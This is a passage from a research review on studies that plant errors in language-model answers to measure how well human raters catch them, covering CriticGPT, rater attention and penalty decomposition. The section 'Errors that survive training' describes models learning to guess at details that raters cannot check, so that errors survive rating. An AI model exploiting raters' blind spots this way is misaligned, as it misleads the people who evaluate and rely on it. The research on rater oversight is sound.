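Most error-injection studies are much closer to the radiologists' test session than to their ordinary work.

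| Study | Share of material with planted errors |
|---|---|
| *BMJ* peer-review trial | Every paper |
| Wu and Aji | Half of the versions, and 77% of comparisons had at least one false answer |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | 67% of answers |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2026 | Half of the answers, not counting refusals |
| Krishna and colleagues, hiring test | Half of the clauses |
| *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* | 47% of answers |
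| Irons and colleagues | About 30% of answers |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% of drafts |

Comparing detection rates across these studies can't show whether people miss more errors when errors are rarer, because the errors, readers and tasks all differ. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the errors had the lowest share of errors in the table, which is consistent with rare errors being harder to catch, but they were also the only group whose main task was to prepare replies. A better test would plant the same errors among either a few or many correct answers and compare how often people caught them.

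It is also hard to know what share of answers should contain errors for a study to be realistic. When Hosking and colleagues checked ordinary model answers, they found factual errors in about 20%, close to the share in the physicians' drafts. But the share depends on how long the answers are and how strictly someone checks them. If short biographies make 20 claims each, and each claim independently has a 5.5% chance of being false, about two-thirds of the biographies will contain at least one false claim. A rater who notices few of these false claims will still think errors are rare.

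People's beliefs about how often errors occur may matter more than the true frequency. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common. They helped mainly with targets that resembled the ones in the extra displays.

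If this carries over to reading, raters who repeatedly see planted false dates might get better at spotting false dates but no better at noticing omissions. The comparison assumes a lot, because someone looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like, while someone reading an explanation may not know what an error would look like or whether there is one.

### Errors that survive training

Training on human ratings could make natural errors harder to catch. Suppose every 100 of a model's answers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of error at the rate raters catch it, two obvious errors and nine subtle ones remain. The total falls from 20 to 11, but the share that raters catch falls from 45% to about 23%.

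In this example, training leaves the subtle errors in place, but it could also encourage them. If raters like specific detail and can't tell whether it is true, a model can get higher ratings by guessing at details. If raters prefer longer answers, training that makes answers longer may also lower their factual precision, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* warns that training hard against systematic flaws in human judgment could lead to dangerous behaviour. Planted errors have not gone through this process, so raters may notice them more easily than the errors that remain in a trained model's answers.

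There is some evidence that raters miss errors that models make on their own. OpenAI researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But both show that some answers in the training data had been rated "flawless" despite serious problems.

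How far this process has shaped current models is unclear, since developers also train them with automatic tests and other signals that don't depend on a rater noticing the error. The kinds of error models make have probably changed too. In 2023, Wu and Aji planted invented names, wrong numbers and bad advice in self-contained answers, and the GPT-4 of that year sometimes invented web links. Many models now look up sources or work through tasks in several steps. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of research on detecting models' errors, describes two resulting problems. A model may make a claim that a retrieved document doesn't support, or it may store a false intermediate result that later steps rely on.

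A reader can expose an invented link by clicking on it. If the link leads to a real article that says something slightly different from the answer, the reader has to compare the two. To imitate this second kind of error, experimenters need to misrepresent real sources. For tasks with many steps, they could plant an error early on and let the model continue from it, as Zhao and colleagues did with the biographies. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) is a step in this direction because it covers errors that may arise over several turns of an interaction as well as false facts in fixed passages.

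### Why researchers still plant errors

The main argument for planting errors is that researchers then know where at least one is, whereas a list of natural errors can be badly incomplete. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier collection had labelled as consistent with their sources. People reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found that 128 of the summaries, about a quarter, contained errors. Using the original labels to test raters would have inflated the false-alarm rate.

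Knowing what the error is also helps people agree in their judgments. In the CriticGPT experiments, contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews of a faulty answer was better. They agreed much more when the answer contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

Researchers also plant errors for practical reasons. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* points out that natural errors are relatively infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to mark. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared how well people find errors when the same reasoning appears in different formats. Natural errors would have varied between formats, so the researchers planted exactly one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and checked each one by hand.

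Above all, as with the altered Moon answer, planting separates the effect of an error from the effects of the answer's length and subject.

Belikova and Rykov describe a compromise they call semi-natural errors, in which researchers provoke a model into making its own mistakes, for example by withholding a document it needs or by choosing questions it is likely to get wrong. This produces too many errors of the kind the method provokes, and someone still has to find them.

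Researchers could also reverse the usual procedure by repairing a natural error, then showing the faulty version to some raters and the repaired version to others. Liu and colleagues have already produced suitable material, since each of their 600 rewritten answers has a faulty original. Some repairs would need further editing, because deleting a false sentence also shortens the answer. This method would keep the type, plausibility and fit of real errors while isolating their effect on ratings. But it could use only errors that somebody had found, so it would leave out the ones that everyone misses.

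## Does a small penalty mean that raters put style above substance?

A small rating penalty does not by itself show that raters put style above substance. Even if planted errors were exactly like natural ones, the penalty could come from raters who missed the error or who read it and believed it. It could also come from raters who recognised the error and let it pass, and only they have put something else above accuracy.

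### Three factors in one penalty

We can write the penalty as a product:

penalty = *n* × *f* × *w*

Here *n* is the share of raters who notice the altered passage, in the sense that they read it and consider whether it is true. The share of those raters who judge it false is *f*, and *w* is the average number of points they then take off. Three very different groups of raters can produce the same penalty of 0.3 points:

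| Raters | Notice the passage | Judge it false | Points taken off | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable but hurried | 30% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Careful but without the knowledge | 100% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Careful, knowledgeable and forgiving | 100% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Individual ratings may not help us tell these groups of raters apart. Suppose everyone would give the original answer a 4. Nobody can take off 0.3 of a point on a whole-number scale, so three in ten of the forgiving raters might give the altered answer a 3 and the rest a 4. The hurried raters and those without the relevant knowledge would produce the same ratings.

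Side-by-side comparisons have the same problem. If raters who recognise an error always choose the correct answer, and everyone else chooses at random, the correct answer's win rate is 0.5 + (*n* × *f*)/2. Wu and Aji's crowd ratings imply a 59% win rate over answers with major errors, which would then mean that 18% of the workers recognised the errors. But the win rate could also be 59% if all the workers recognised the errors and usually cared more about something else.

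The product is a simplification because it assumes that raters who don't recognise the error give the altered answer the same rating they would have given the original. An invented detail might make the answer more appealing, and a clumsy edit might make it less so. Researchers can measure the effect of clumsiness with sham edits. Some raters will also be only half convinced that a claim is false, and so take off less.

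### The case for "style over substance"

"Putting style above substance" can mean that style affects ratings more than accuracy does, or that raters care more about style than accuracy. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least among crowd workers. Wu and Aji's workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, and in Hosking and colleagues' study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did.

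The experiment by Warren and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Most participants saw a chatbot's answer with a sign that the chatbot had high or low confidence in it. The researchers assigned the signs at random, so the signs gave no information about whether an answer was correct. The average accuracy rating was 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence sign. This 0.15-point difference is the same size as the penalty for incorrect answers, so the signs affected accuracy ratings as much as correctness did.

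Wu and Aji's crowd workers did not penalize major errors more heavily when asked about accuracy separately. One could argue that they still put style above substance, because style had already shaped what they believed and they had no independent judgment of accuracy to report. The signs of confidence fit this argument well, because they changed the accuracy ratings themselves.

But a person who believes a false answer because it looks reliable hasn't chosen style over truth. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users before the experiment, one said she would assume that a very confident chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. She was treating confidence as evidence of accuracy, and had no way of knowing that this evidence was worthless. The second claim, about what raters care about, needs evidence from people who know the answer is wrong.

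### Errors that raters can't judge or don't reach

An experiment with planted errors shows how much the second factor, judging a passage false, can vary even when raters are almost certain to notice the passage. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had prepared it by hand. The workers were asked whether that value was right, so it was hard to overlook.

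The workers corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the category definitions, even though the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct value that required the same understanding. There were ten tables in all, so some of these differences may be due to particular tables. Still, it is hard to believe that the same people stopped caring about accuracy only when the definitions were involved.

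Raters may not reach the error in a long answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 crowd workers read 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses before choosing the more helpful one. The text was blurry until the worker moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could estimate which words each person read and for how long. Workers spent roughly a third of a second per word. The two responses in a pair averaged 272 words together, which works out to about a minute and a half per pair.

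Workers rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. de Langis and colleagues conclude that people often decide before they have finished reading. An error in the last sentence is therefore less likely to affect the rating than the same error in the first. This matters because errors were more common after the first sentence in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues checked.

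Reading with the mouse is slower than ordinary reading, which may have encouraged skipping. Skipping isn't always careless, since a rater can tell that a response is off topic without finishing it. Pairs of workers who agreed on the better response had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed.

The instructions may also lead raters to give accuracy less weight. The workers in the mouse-tracking study had to pick the more helpful response, and Wu and Aji's criteria included the level of detail. A rater who follows such instructions may reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one small mistake to a brief answer with none.

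It depends on the mistake. If the Moon answer gave the length of the Moon's rotation as 25 days instead of 27, its explanation of why we always see the same side would still hold, so a small penalty would be sensible. A small penalty is harder to defend for "the Sun's gravity", because that mistake leaves the reader with a false explanation.

### What experts weigh against accuracy

Experts who read carefully also balance accuracy against other qualities. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts read pairs of answers to 140 questions from Reddit. A person wrote one answer in each pair, and either another person or GPT-3 wrote the other. The experts chose the better answer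 and explained why, spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. They made 260 judgments, with explanations that averaged 174 words.

The researchers then analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 comments by crowd workers who had compared answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations, and the crowd workers mentioned it in 20 comments. Completeness decided the choice in 12 explanations and six comments. But both groups most often chose an answer because it was easier to understand.

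The true difference over accuracy is probably smaller than 36 to 20, because the experts' form included an instruction to point out factual errors, while the crowd workers' comments were optional and averaged only 46 words. The two groups also judged different questions. The finding about ease of understanding is more informative, because the experts put it first even though they had been told to point out errors. Ease of understanding is also a matter of substance here, since the questions came mainly from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and an accurate answer is little use to a reader who can't follow it.

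In one case, two physicists disagreed about which answer better explained how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. One answer compared sound to ocean waves. The first physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse (they vibrate across their direction of travel), while sound waves are longitudinal (they vibrate along it). The second preferred it because the comparison was easy to picture. The second physicist presumably knew the difference but thought a useful image mattered more. This physicist did weigh accuracy against presentation, and it's not obvious that the choice was wrong.

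The experts also tended to choose longer answers. Always picking the longer one would have matched 68% of their choices, compared with 52% to 57% of the choices made by WebGPT's crowd workers. The crowd workers were more likely than the experts to give conciseness as a deciding reason. A preference for length therefore does not by itself indicate careless reading. A longer answer may cover more of the question, and raters need some knowledge to see what a short one has left out.

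Raters who value completeness can still reward an error. An expert comparing two answers on why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides preferred the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes over the one that offered a single theory. The environmental cause was that the sides of the head get less sun, which is not an established explanation for this pattern of hair loss. The expert added that baldness is mainly genetic, a cause that both answers had missed. Even a specialist seems to have given an answer credit for including more causes when one of them was doubtful.

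### Checking an answer and rating one

People who use AI for themselves say they check its output more than a rating task usually encourages. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of 1,503 American adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute in May 2025. It included an open-ended question about whether, why and how people checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing the results with other sources. Some checked because they were responsible for the work or would be embarrassed to pass on a mistake. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant, because they trusted the AI, or because checking would use up the time the AI had saved.

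A paid rater has few of these reasons to check. The question is somebody else's, nobody will act on the answer, and looking things up reduces the rater's hourly earnings. In 54% of comparisons, the workers whom de Langis and colleagues tracked returned to a section they had already read, but they most often went back to the response they ended up choosing. Rereading can help a rater spot a contradiction or a confusing sentence, but it won't show that John Zen doesn't exist.

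A small penalty in a rating task may therefore understate how heavily people penalize errors in answers they intend to use, especially if they look things up. However, the survey gives little reason to think people at home would catch the more plausible errors. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when an answer's only errors are hard to spot, because nothing prompts the person to check.

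People's answers about checking also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In the open question, 13% said they always checked. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users with a list of specific checking habits, only 14 (1.4%) counted as always verifying responses. Both surveys relied on self-reports rather than observed behavior.

### How to tell missing an error from forgiving it

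Experimenters can separate recognising an error from weighing it in at least four ways, and each explanation predicts a different result.

| Test | If raters mostly fail to recognise the error | If raters recognise it but forgive it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask raters to mark errors after rating | Few mark it, and those who do have given low ratings | Many mark it but have given high ratings |
| Show raters the error and let them rate again | Ratings fall sharply | Ratings hardly change |
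| Vary the error and the style in one experiment | Style may change how many people mark the error | Style changes ratings even among people who mark the error |
| Pay raters for accuracy | More find the error, if they are able to check it | Little change, because most had already found it |

The simplest test is to ask raters to mark errors after they have rated an answer. Once they know they are looking for mistakes, though, they may reread the answer and find one they had missed, so they should also say whether they noticed each error before giving the rating. Researchers also need to compare how the same people rate correct answers, since those who find the most errors may be harsher in general. This could be why the *BMJ*'s reviewers who reported the biased randomisation were also more likely to recommend rejection.

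Marking errors should also take as little work as possible. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to enter the correct value whenever they said the AI's value was wrong. Those workers made fewer corrections and let more errors through. If raters must write a paragraph about every error, researchers may mistake reluctance to write for failure to notice.

Showing people the error is the most direct way to measure how much it matters to them, because it removes the first two factors. Warren and colleagues came closest to this test when they collected a second round of ratings after participants had learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence sign, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

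We can use these ratings to estimate how well people had recognised the errors before the reveal. The difference in trust between correct and incorrect answers was then only about 4% of what it became afterwards. If trust rises in proportion to how likely people think an answer is to be correct, their estimates of that likelihood had differed by about 4 percentage points between correct and incorrect answers. Even if the reveal doubled the weight people gave to the error, their estimates would have differed by only about 9 points.

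Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of confidence or source sign also had no detectable effect on their trust. They seem to have relied on the signs only before then. This is the best evidence against the idea that ordinary readers care more about presentation than truth, although it concerns three short answers and trust in a chatbot, not the quality of a long answer.

In a closer test, raters would see the false sentence highlighted, along with the correct fact, and rate the same answer again. As a comparison, some raters should see a true sentence highlighted instead, since being asked a second time may itself change a rating. The software for this is simple, and the interface that Gharsallah and colleagues built for their evaluators could already display the differences between an altered answer and its correct version.

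Experiments that vary error and style together can show whether style hides errors or merely adds points. Warren and colleagues found no sign that a high-confidence label changed the accuracy penalty for a wrong answer, but the penalty was only 0.15 points, so the label had little to reduce. Wu and Aji varied length and factual errors together. Crowd workers preferred the longer version by 121 Elo points when both versions were correct and by 88 when both had major errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If workers had recognised that the extra detail was false, the longer version's advantage should have shrunk more clearly. Neither experiment asked people to mark the errors, so neither can show at which step style affected the ratings.

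Two experiments have paid people for accuracy, with disappointing results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The offer was weak because, for a worker with an average chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence on top of the £1.95 payment.

Jain and colleagues made a much better offer to online participants who checked single sentences from AI answers. Anyone who judged at least 80% correctly received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On sentences the AI checker was unsure about, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus slowed people down, so they were probably trying harder. On sentences the checker had got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this increase was only just statistically significant and was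 one of several comparisons.

These people were looking for errors from the start, so the bonus tested their ability and effort, not how much weight they gave to accuracy. An 80% target may also have seemed out of reach on such difficult sentences. In a later round without a bonus, people from the same pool judged 74.1% of these sentences correctly. By then, many had experience with fact-checking tasks, although stronger raters may also have been more likely to take part.
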